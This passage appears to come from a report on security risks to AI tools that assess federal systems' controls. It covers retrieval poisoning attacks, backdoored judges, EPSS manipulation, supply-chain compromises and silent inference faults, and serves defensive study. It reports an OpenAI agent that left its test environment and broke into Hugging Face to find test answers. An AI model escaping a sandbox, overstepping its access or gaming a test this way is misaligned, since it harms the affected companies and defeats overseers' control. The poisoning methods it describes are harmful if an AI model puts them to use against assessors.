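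These measures detect a model that someone swapped or altered after release, but not one poisoned before release, because a publisher can knowingly or unknowingly sign a backdoored model. (A model file that runs malicious code when someone opens it is a separate software problem.) If a commercial model runs on the provider's servers, the agency never receives the file, so it can only record the version and rely on the provider's assurances.

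Searching a finished model for a backdoor is difficult. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers designed most existing methods for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. High scores on ordinary tests don't rule out a backdoor either, as *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes about AI judges in general. Tong and colleagues had more success with merging, which averages the parameters of two or more models. Merging cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero while preserving the judge's performance, but an agency can merge models only if it has their parameters.

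Another option is to check each of an agent's actions before it runs. A monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built to do this caught every malicious action in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate ones, although all the malicious actions were the same command. Such a monitor could stop a backdoored assessment agent from sending out vulnerability reports, but not from writing a false "satisfied", because the agent is supposed to record findings.

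To catch false findings, an agency could have a model from a different developer judge the same controls and have a person review any disagreements. A backdoor in one company's fine-tuning data would probably not exist in the other company's model. This check works less well against poisoned web pages, since both developers may have copied them into their training data.

### Planted passages in the reference collection

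Many assessment tools search a collection of reference documents as well as the applicant's package. The collection might include NIST's catalog, the agency's policies, findings from earlier assessments, and guidance on interpreting controls. Anyone who can add to the collection can try to change later findings without altering the model.

A planted passage works only if retrieval selects it and it then sways the model's answer, so a defense can target either step. In the contractor example, an attacker might add a page to an internal guidance site stating that a review at contract renewal meets the one-day limit for removing accounts. If retrieval selects the page 90 percent of the time, and the model follows it in 80 percent of those cases, the attack succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of the time.

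Retrieval is probably easier to manipulate in a government assessment tool than in a general chatbot. Someone attacking a chatbot has to guess how people will phrase a question, but an assessment tool often searches with the wording of the control, which NIST publishes.

*PoisonedRAG*, released by Zou and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known early attack of this kind. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes it as a two-stage attack that manipulates both retrieval and the generated answer. Planting five texts for each targeted question in collections of millions made the attack succeed about 90 percent of the time. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a later attack, Phantom, that needs only one planted document.

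Many attacks repeat the expected question in the planted text so that retrieval will select it, and defenders learned to look for the repetition. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this repetition and makes the planted documents less alike, so that software cannot easily group them. The attack succeeded against seven defenses, on three open-weight and two proprietary models.

Some tools use a second model to reorder the search results before the main model reads them, and an attacker may poison this model too. When Tong and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the training data for such a model, it ranked the planted document first about 97 percent of the time.

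These tests mostly used factual questions with short answers, where what a model learned in training can contradict a false claim. A model has no prior knowledge of an agency's internal rules, so a planted rule could mislead it more easily than a planted fact. This has not been tested for control assessments.

### Filtering passages and controlling edits

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes retrieving more documents as one part of a larger defense. Five planted passages make up half of a list of ten but only a tenth of a list of fifty. However, a model may judge less accurately when it has more text to read, as the tests with full policy documents and extra program code suggested.

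*RAGuard* (2026) describes a filter that works after retrieval. The model answers using all the retrieved documents, then answers again with each document left out in turn. The filter flags a document if removing it substantially changes the answer or makes the model more certain. This test makes sense for factual questions, where several untampered documents should support the same answer.

In a control assessment, the same filter could flag the most important genuine passage. Only page 312 of the security plan mentions the contractors' separate logins. Removing that passage would change the finding from "other than satisfied" to "satisfied", just as removing a planted passage might. If the tool automatically discarded flagged passages, the filter itself would cause the assessment to miss the gap. Showing flagged passages to a person would be safer.

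*CamoDocs* makes a related criticism of defenses that group similar documents and delete suspicious groups, because deleting a group can also remove evidence the model needs. An agency should therefore ask a vendor how many legitimate passages a filter discards and how many planted ones it catches. *GuardRAG* (2026), another defense that filters after retrieval, measures both.

Controlling who can edit the collection is simpler and probably more effective. An agency's collection can be small and closed, whereas the experiments often assume that strangers can add text, as they can on the web. The agency could get official texts directly from their issuers, have a second person approve each change, and log edits. If it also saved a copy of the collection used in each assessment, an investigator who later found a planted page could identify the findings that might have relied on it.

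The agency should apply the same rules to the model's scoring instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites work in which changing a judge model's scoring instructions was enough to steer its preferences, without access to the model or its training data.

Closed collections are harder to maintain when a tool draws on earlier packages, as CMS's RapidATO did, because every system's authors can then contribute to the reference material for everyone else. Labeling each passage with its author would let the tool use official guidance to interpret a control and treat text from old packages only as examples.

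### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability. It can help agencies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains it. A score of 0.82 means an 82 percent chance of exploitation within the next 30 days, as the security company CrowdStrike explains. EPSS also gives each vulnerability a percentile that ranks it against all the others.

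*Exploiting Trusted Systems* (Ikar, 2024) lists the main types of the model's 1,477 inputs. Outsiders can easily influence some, including Twitter mentions and the presence of exploit code on the software-sharing site GitHub. Others, such as a listing in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, are harder to fake. The model also uses the vulnerability's description, severity ratings and age, and the software vendor's name.

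Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, chose an old vulnerability with no exploit code on GitHub and few mentions on Twitter. He posted machine-written tweets about it and created a GitHub project that supposedly contained an exploit but held only an empty file. The vulnerability's EPSS score then rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving it from the 41st percentile to the 51st.

These scores, which Ikar describes as probabilities, are almost certainly percentages. Most vulnerabilities score well below 1 percent, so one with a 10 percent chance of exploitation would rank far above the 41st percentile. If the scores are percentages, the estimated chance rose by 0.04 percentage points, or 4 in 10,000. The change in rank looks large only because so many vulnerabilities have very low scores.

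The experiment covered one vulnerability and changed two inputs together, so it cannot show which input mattered. Something else could have moved the score, although Ikar notes that the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. His article reports no response from the model's maintainers. They released a new version in March 2025, and the same method may work better or worse on it.

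### Raising a score and lowering one

Raising a score mainly wastes effort, because engineers hurry to fix something that attackers are unlikely to use. It can also hide risk indirectly. Suppose a team can fix only 20 vulnerabilities a month and always picks those with the highest scores. If an attacker pushes five harmless ones into that group, five dangerous ones have to wait. Ikar's shift was far too small to do this, since the vulnerability only reached the middle of the ranking.

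Lowering a score hides risk directly, but no one appears to have published a demonstration of it. An outsider can add tweets but can't easily delete other people's. Attackers can also keep their exploit code private, which leaves the score lower than it would otherwise be.

A software vendor may have more influence over the EPSS scores of flaws in its own products. Vendors often write the public entries for these flaws, and EPSS uses details such as whether an attacker can work remotely or needs to log in first. A vendor could in principle lower a score by making the flaw look harder to exploit than it is. This may be easier now that NIST no longer analyzes every entry.

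Comparing several scores helps only if they come from separate evidence. EPSS uses severity ratings and CISA's catalog as inputs, so its agreement with either is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources. It is better to compare a score with facts about the agency's own system, such as whether an attacker could reach the flaw over the internet.

Ikar recommends monitoring scores and investigating sudden changes. An assessment tool could record each score with its date. It could also let a high EPSS score raise a vulnerability's priority, but never let a low score reduce the priority of an internet-reachable vulnerability. This rule would limit the damage if an attacker lowered a score, but the attacker could still waste the team's time by raising others.

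## Software flaws and misconfigurations in the assessment tool

An assessment tool relies on ordinary software to run its language model, fetch the model's evidence and store its findings. This software has flaws like any other. An intruder who exploits one can edit the evidence before the model reads it, or the finding after the model has written it, and so doesn't need to mislead or poison the model.

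### The software around the model

To check the control that requires an agency to remove a departing person's accounts within one day, a workflow framework runs the assessment steps in order. It calls connectors, small programs that log in to other systems, to fetch the list of departures from the personnel office and the active accounts from each database. It then sends the evidence and instructions to the serving engine, which holds the model in memory and returns the model's answer. The framework saves the finding in a result store, usually a database, and a log records each step.

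| Part | What an intruder could read | A change that could alter a finding unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow framework | Instructions, evidence and often the passwords for the other parts | Skip one search, or add a line to the instructions |
| Connector | Login details and raw data from the systems under assessment | Leave one server or account out of the imported data |
| Serving engine | Every prompt and answer | Swap the model, or edit its answers on chosen controls |
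| Result store | The system's known weaknesses | Turn "other than satisfied" into "satisfied" |
| Log | Copies of evidence and answers | Remove the entries that would expose the other changes |

Deleting data can mislead the model as effectively as changing it. The framework will probably report an error if an intruder deletes a whole scan, but deleting only ten lines gives the model a shorter list of flaws, which looks like the result of better maintenance.

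The result store is the simplest target for someone who wants a false finding. In the 300-control example, the tool that misses 3 of the 15 gaps gives the official a list of about 26 problems, 12 of them real. An intruder who changes the two most serious findings to passes leaves a list of about 24. Testing the model would not reveal this, because the model judged both controls correctly. An investigator would have to compare the stored findings with the model's original answers, recorded in a log that the intruder could not edit. Running the assessment again is a weaker check, because a model can answer differently on the same evidence, so the investigator could not tell tampering from chance.

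### Langflow and other workflow frameworks

Langflow is a free web application for building AI agents by connecting ready-made parts on a screen instead of writing code. Versions before 1.3.0 ran code sent by anyone who could reach the server, without requiring a login, according to Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025). (RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's computer over a network.) CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on May 5, 2025. In MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE* (2025), CISA rates the attack as automatable and its technical impact as "total".

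An intruder who takes over a workflow framework can usually reach more than one server, because the framework holds the passwords for the connectors and the result store. The intruder could use them to read an agency's list of weaknesses or change its findings.

Updating Langflow once did not solve the problem. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026) reports that CISA listed another flaw in March 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies until April 8 to fix it. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) records another in July. A flaw in August again let attackers run code without logging in, and it affected default installations of every version from 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, according to CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow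 OSS*. An agency that had moved to version 1.3.0 in 2025 to fix the first flaw would therefore have been vulnerable to this one.

Attackers have exploited at least four Langflow flaws in about 15 months. A catalog entry confirms that attacks took place but doesn't identify the victims or what the attackers took. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone used Langflow to alter a security finding, or that any victim was running a government assessment tool.

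### Model files that run code

Loading a model can also run an attacker's code. Developers have for years used pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding saved objects, even though a model file should need to hold only numbers. The computer follows those instructions when it opens the file, and an attacker can add one that starts a program. The model may still load and answer normally, so a test of its answers would find nothing wrong. The program has the serving engine's permissions and could copy every prompt, including the evidence.

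Such a program is easier to keep out than a backdoor in the model's parameters. A newer file format called safetensors stores the numbers and their labels but no instructions. Since early 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has by default blocked arbitrary instructions in the files it loads. But some older code turns this protection off, and some models come with separate program files that the user has to run.

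Serving engines can have the same weakness even when no model file is involved. A large model may run on several machines that constantly exchange data. If they send that data as pickled objects over a connection that outsiders can reach, an outsider can send an instruction instead of data.

A file with a matching hash can still be unsafe to open, so a cautious agency would first open an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and no internet access.

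### The Trivy and LiteLLM compromises

Trivy is a free scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and its reports are the sort of evidence an assessment tool imports. In March 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Trivy that stole passwords. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, traces the attack to a misconfiguration in the automated system that builds and publishes the scanner. In late February attackers exploited the misconfiguration to steal a privileged token, a kind of password for software. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, and the attackers used those to publish the malicious version on March 19.

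The attackers also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy in other organizations' automated builds, pointing them to malicious code. Many builds request components by label, so they fetched this code even though nobody had changed their settings.

The first half of the 204-line altered script collected passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. The second half was the original scanning code, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua reported stolen secrets and, on some developers' machines, a program that let the attackers return, but no false scan results. An assessment tool that imported a report that day would probably have received accurate evidence, even though the scanner was compromised. But the attackers controlled the script that ran the scan, so they could also have removed flaws from its report.

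Aqua contained the March 19 attack in about three hours, although one component stayed exposed until the next morning. The attackers returned on March 22 and published two more malicious versions. Aqua found no sign that its commercial products were affected.

The stolen secrets soon led to a breach of a government system. The European Commission had installed a compromised copy of Trivy through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that this gave the attackers a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on March 19. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data came from websites hosted for up to 71 clients, at least 29 of them other EU bodies.

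The attackers did not alter any of the websites. The stolen key also allowed management of other Commission accounts, though CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into them. A software scanner does not need access to such a key, and CERT-EU advises organizations to limit the cloud credentials that automated builds can use.

LiteLLM, a software library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format, was apparently another victim. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its developers believe the attack began with Trivy, which they used to scan their code for security problems. On March 24, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the public index from which Python programmers install software. These versions were designed to steal passwords and cloud keys, and they stayed up for about 40 minutes. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in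 litellm version 1.82.7*, relayed an advisory that the code also installed a backdoor, so the attackers could have done more than steal secrets.

An assessment tool that used LiteLLM would send every prompt and receive every finding through it. A malicious version could in principle rewrite those findings, but the developers' advisory does not report that this happened. The wider campaign also seems to have been aimed at theft. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that the campaign reached more than 1,000 cloud software environments.

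Organizations that used LiteLLM's official packaged image were not affected, because the image pinned its software to exact versions. Aqua recommends a stricter form of pinning, in which a build requests each component by its full hash instead of a label that someone can move. But pinned software also misses security updates. An agency that had pinned an old version of Langflow would have kept its flaws, so someone has to review pinned versions regularly.

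### Misconfigured access

Intruders can sometimes get in without exploiting a coding error, because an administrator has given part of the tool more access than it needs or left it open to people who should not reach it.

The clearest example of a misconfiguration is a workflow framework that accepts connections from the whole internet. There is little reason to expose it to anyone but assessors and a few administrators. Keeping it on an internal network would have forced attackers to get into that network before they could exploit the Langflow flaws, although the flaws themselves would have remained.

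Shared credentials make a theft more damaging and harder to investigate. If five connectors log in with the same account, anyone who steals the password from one can use the access of all five, and the log shows the same account name whichever connector acted. Replacing the password means updating five programs at once, and if one breaks, an administrator may be tempted to leave the old password working for a while. Aqua's incomplete replacement of its credentials shows how much damage a leftover credential can do.

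Write access is dangerous when a tool only needs to read. A connector that checks login settings should not be able to change them. If it can, an intruder could use it to switch on multi-factor login just before the check and switch it off afterwards, so the evidence would be accurate only at the moment of collection. An agent with the same permission could make the change by following a planted instruction. In February, an automated bot with a stolen token used write access to delete every published release of the Trivy scanner from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, according to the security company StepSecurity.

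In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioral scientist who advises organizations on AI, proposes sorting government AI into three levels by what it is allowed to do. Advisory systems read approved information and suggest an output, bounded agents take reversible actions within tight limits, and consequential agents can run code on live systems or alter important records. An assessment tool that drafts findings for a person to enter would be advisory, but the same tool would be consequential if it could write them into the official record itself. Tsipursky would also require a written statement of each agent's credentials, network reach and permitted actions, which would give an authorizing official something specific to check.

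Logs need separate protection because an intruder who can edit them can hide their other actions. One method adds to each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. However, an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all the later hashes. The tool should therefore send its log to a second system, where its account can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

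The assessment tool is itself a federal system and needs its own authorization to operate (ATO). An agency should have it assessed independently, because an intruder who controlled the tool could make it report every control as passed.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Organizations download open-weight models and datasets from Hugging Face's website, so an agency that runs its own model may well have downloaded it there. On July 16, 2026, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used.

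The agent came from OpenAI and had left the environment where the company was testing its models' hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Hugging Face later said that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to such tests. The agent also read operational records of search queries, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

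Agencies that download models most need to know whether the agent changed any. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it found its published software clean. These are the company's own findings, although outside forensic specialists worked with it. An intruder with a different aim might have tried to alter a popular model, and the change could then have spread to every assessment tool built on it.

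SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that stolen credentials mattered more in this intrusion than any novel technique. It recommends familiar measures, such as giving each service as little access as possible and short-lived credentials. These measures are more urgent against an agent that works through thousands of attempts, because it can try every password it finds wherever it might work.

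Hugging Face could establish what the agent had done because it had a record of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. The company used AI models to analyze this record in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the record contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. An agency investigating a compromised assessment tool could face the same problem. It would also have another reason to analyze the logs on its own computers, since they might list the agency's unpatched flaws.

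### The falling cost of an intrusion

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

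Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no planted way in. The models did their own security research and built their own tools. As recently as the spring, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of its easier networks, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. Automated protection software was running, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for or responding to intruders. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services.

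A misconfigured router also helped the models. They had no login credentials, but the router let them reach internal services that they should have been able to reach only by breaking into other machines first. AISI had spent five months on the network, with help from a specialist security company and a design review by the NCSC. If they could misconfigure a router in a network they were deliberately hardening, an agency's staff could easily make the same mistake in the network around an assessment tool.

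The $168 is therefore the computing cost of a successful run in favorable conditions, and a real attack would probably cost more. If defenders stopped 19 of every 20 attempts and each attempt cost $168, an attacker would spend about $3,360 per success, which is still cheap compared with weeks of an expert's time. The 19 failures might be a bigger problem for the attacker than the cost, because any of them could alert the defenders.

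The result is only indirect evidence about assessment tools, because AISI tested a company network, not the software around a language model. But the two are similar in many ways, since an assessment tool often runs inside an agency's network and holds logins to many other systems. Its connectors may be small programs that only a few agencies use and that experts had little reason to study in the past. When a search for flaws costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker can afford to examine obscure software too.

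Easier attacks also affect authorizations that agencies have already granted. The NCSC advised organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The advice does not bind U.S. agencies. But an authorizing official who accepted a flaw in 2025 because exploiting it would take rare skill has reason to reconsider, even if the system has not changed. An assessment tool that reuses the old risk rating would carry the outdated judgment into the new authorization package.

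### One agent with many agencies' weaknesses

Someone who breaks into one agency's assessment tool can learn that agency's weaknesses. CSET's proposed reciprocity agents would make much more of this information available in one place by drawing on the repositories of FedRAMP, the military and the intelligence agencies. Carroll calls this aggregation of data the proposal's most pressing risk.

Combined reports are more useful to an attacker than separate ones. One report might show that an agency has not fixed a flaw in a shared cloud service. With a hundred reports, an attacker would see which agencies have the same flaw, which of them hold the most sensitive data and which have the weakest defenses around it.

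Suppose 100 agencies each keep their own repository, and each repository has a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year. On average, one is breached per year. If the breaches are independent, there is almost no chance that all 100 happen in the same year. Now add an agent that can read every repository and has the same 1 percent chance of a breach. The average roughly doubles to two exposed repositories per year, because each repository can still be breached directly. There is also a 1 in 100 chance each year that an intruder gets everything through the agent. The real chance is probably higher, since attackers would put far more effort into such a valuable target.

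Carroll proposes that a joint task force of military, intelligence and federal AI experts govern and audit the agents. Safeguards could include masking the names of systems and military units, having a person review data before it leaves the system, and regularly attacking the agent to see whether it can be tricked into leaking data or turned against the government's own systems.

Masking would offer limited protection because a distinctive combination of software can identify a system without its name. The agent also has to warn the right team about a new flaw, so a list linking the masked names to the real ones must exist, and the task force would have to prevent the agent from accessing it. Human review would protect better against bulk theft, but it would delay the urgent warnings that are the agent's main purpose. The task force could reduce the delay by letting short warnings through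 automatically and requiring review only for large or unusual exports.

These safeguards mostly protect secrecy, but an intruder could also do harm by altering or deleting the reports the agent passes on. If someone deleted one report of a flaw in a shared cloud service, none of the systems that use the service would receive a warning, and their red teams would have no reason to test for the flaw. Each assessor could number and digitally sign its reports so that a receiving agency could detect an altered report from its signature and a missing one from the gap in the numbers.

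## Faults that change results without raising an error

Even without tampering, an assessment tool can produce wrong findings because of a silent fault, which is a malfunction that changes results without producing an error message. If the serving engine crashes, there is no report and someone restarts it. If the engine damages the prompt or selects the wrong words from the model's output, the tool still returns 300 findings with justifications. Fixing the engine might correct those findings, but it would not correct errors caused by the model misjudging the evidence.

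Many bugs in the software that runs language models don't cause a crash. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of 929 bugs in five serving engines, in which more than 35 percent of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or hangs. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) found that poor output accounted for about a third of the failures that users of open-source models reported. Both figures include faults that a user would notice at once, such as a hang or endless repetition.

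*Ekka* (2026) is more relevant because it covers only silent errors, drawn from 70 reports about the serving engines vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, at about 44 percent, was text that looked valid but scored lower on standard tests. None of these studies could count unreported faults.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail silent faults in a commercial service. Three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse that August and September.

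| Fault | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | August 5 to September 16 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting made unlikely words likely | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Faulty code sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Late August to September 12 | Not published |

The first bug sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the problem much worse. Engineers began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished on September 16. The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud platform and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

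At the initial rate of 0.8 percent, an assessment with 300 requests would have had an average of 2.4 misrouted requests. But the errors would probably have clustered, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. An agent that worked through all 300 controls in one session might have had no misrouted requests or many.

The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into program code. A person reading the answer would probably notice them. But an assessment tool might hide this symptom if its software allowed only the findings "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", because the stray characters could never appear in the finding.

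The third bug was the hardest to trace. Before choosing each word, the engine ranks candidates by probability, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the top ones. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates. The error occurred only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time. In August, engineers removed a December 2024 workaround that had been hiding the bug, because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

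Anthropic's usual tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The test scores were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. User complaints eventually prompted the investigation. Complaints would be a weaker warning in an authorization, because an applicant who receives a false "satisfied" finding has no reason to complain.

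OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported several small causes rather than one large one. One was a bug in the software that forces the model's output into a required structure. The bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25 percent of sessions. Assessment tools often use the same kind of software to get well-formed findings.

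Automated diagnosis may shorten such investigations. According to the University of Washington's summary of *Ekka* (2026), the diagnostic tool of the same name identified the cause of 80 percent of 17 known bugs on the first try, at about $30 each. It also found four new bugs that developers confirmed. However, someone normally has to suspect a fault before paying for a diagnosis.

### Different answers to identical input

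A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when nothing has broken. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the engine normally picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the engine always takes the most likely token, so the answer should never change.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and first diverged at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens,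 New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

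A serving engine processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size determines how it divides long sums among the chip's processors. A different batch size can therefore change the order of addition and slightly alter the probabilities, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally likely. As a result, a user's answer can change with the amount of traffic from other users. Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's normal calculations give identical results if the whole batch is the same, although many engineers had blamed the variation on processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

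An agency could therefore get a different finding on Tuesday than on Monday because the server was busier. This is most likely for borderline controls, where the model is close to undecided. It can also happen indirectly when the model reasons at length before giving a finding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in an answer can lead reasoning models down different chains of thought and change their accuracy. The 80 answers about Feynman are not an error rate, though, because Queens is part of New York City and both versions of his birthplace were correct.

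Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the arithmetic routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but generating them was slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is still about 60 percent longer than the standard time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the developers of SGLang soon adopted the method.

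The delay probably doesn't matter for an assessment that runs overnight. Repeatable answers would also help an investigator who suspected that an intruder had altered a stored finding. With the same evidence, software and hardware, a second run should reproduce the original finding exactly, so a difference would suggest tampering or a fault. The fix does not improve accuracy, because it makes wrong findings repeatable too.

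### Models at reduced precision

Quantization reduces a model's precision, which is how many bits a computer uses to store each number. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter but 35 at four bits. An agency can therefore run a quantized model on cheaper hardware, which is attractive if it has to keep sensitive evidence on its own computers.

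The smaller model approximates the original. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software scales groups of parameters and rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. Eight-bit versions generally lose little accuracy on standard tests. Losses tend to grow at four bits and below, but the effect depends on the model, the method and the task. An agency that buys a tool based on the full-precision model's results could therefore be running a less accurate model under the same name.

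Precision can also cause faults without quantization. Anthropic traced the problem behind the December 2024 workaround to its chips doing some calculations at 16 bits and others at 32. The most likely word could differ between the two sets of calculations, and the engine sometimes dropped that word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found significant variation in answers with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Changing the number or type of GPUs was enough to alter the answers.

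### Changes to versions and settings

A tool that an agency tests in January may behave differently in March. Some model names refer to whatever version the provider currently offers, and the tool's vendor can change the instructions or settings around the model without changing the model's name. The reports keep the same format, so a reader may see no sign of the change.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes two such changes to its coding agent. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium to make answers faster, though quality had been slightly lower for most tasks in its own tests. A message in the product explained the change, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.

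The second change, made on April 16, added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. If a similar change lowered an assessment tool's accuracy by three percentage points, nine more of its 300 findings would be wrong.

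These changes affected Claude Code and two related products, including a kit for building agents. They did not affect direct requests to the models, so an agency that built its assessment agent with the kit might have been affected while another that called the same model directly was not.

Hardware can change too. Tibo reported that OpenAI found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them from service. To narrow the search, the team also removed more than 60 switches that controlled optional features. Customers of a commercial service can't normally see which machine handled a request or which switches were on.

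Many providers let customers request a fixed, dated version of a model. An assessment tool should record that version with every finding, along with the tool's own settings and instructions. This record would help an agency identify findings that a later change might have affected. It would not have exposed the 2025 bugs at Anthropic, because those were in the software and hardware settings around models that had not changed.

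### Input that never reaches the model

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. If a prompt is too long, some software rejects it with an error, but other software cuts off the excess and continues. At 500 tokens per page, the full 400-page security plan has 200,000 tokens. If a tool sends it to a model that accepts 128,000, software that keeps the beginning would pass on no more than the first 256 pages. It would cut off the exception for contractors on page 312, and the model would correctly report no problem in the text it received. If the software kept the end of the prompt instead, it might cut off the agency's instructions.

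A tool that uses retrieval can list the passages it selected, but if the engine silently truncates a document, the tool's records may show that it sent the whole document even though the engine processed only part of it. The engine can prevent this confusion by returning the number of tokens it processed, so that the tool can compare it with the number it sent.

Agents can also lose information in the middle of a task. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear an agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later step. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests missed the bug, which Anthropic fixed on April 10. An assessment agent that waited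 overnight for someone to grant it access could have triggered the same bug and lost its record of why it had marked an account for closer examination.

Some agents replace a long conversation with a summary when it fills the context window. Tibo reported that OpenAI's tests confirmed Codex performed worse as a session accumulated summaries, but he did not say by how much. This happened partly because later summaries included earlier ones. An agency could avoid most of this problem by starting a new session, with the original evidence, for each control or small group of controls.

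### Flipped bits in a graphics processor

Even correct software can give wrong results if the model's data changes in memory. Radiation or a faulty chip can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. An attacker can also flip bits by reading certain rows of memory so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from neighboring rows, a technique called Rowhammer.

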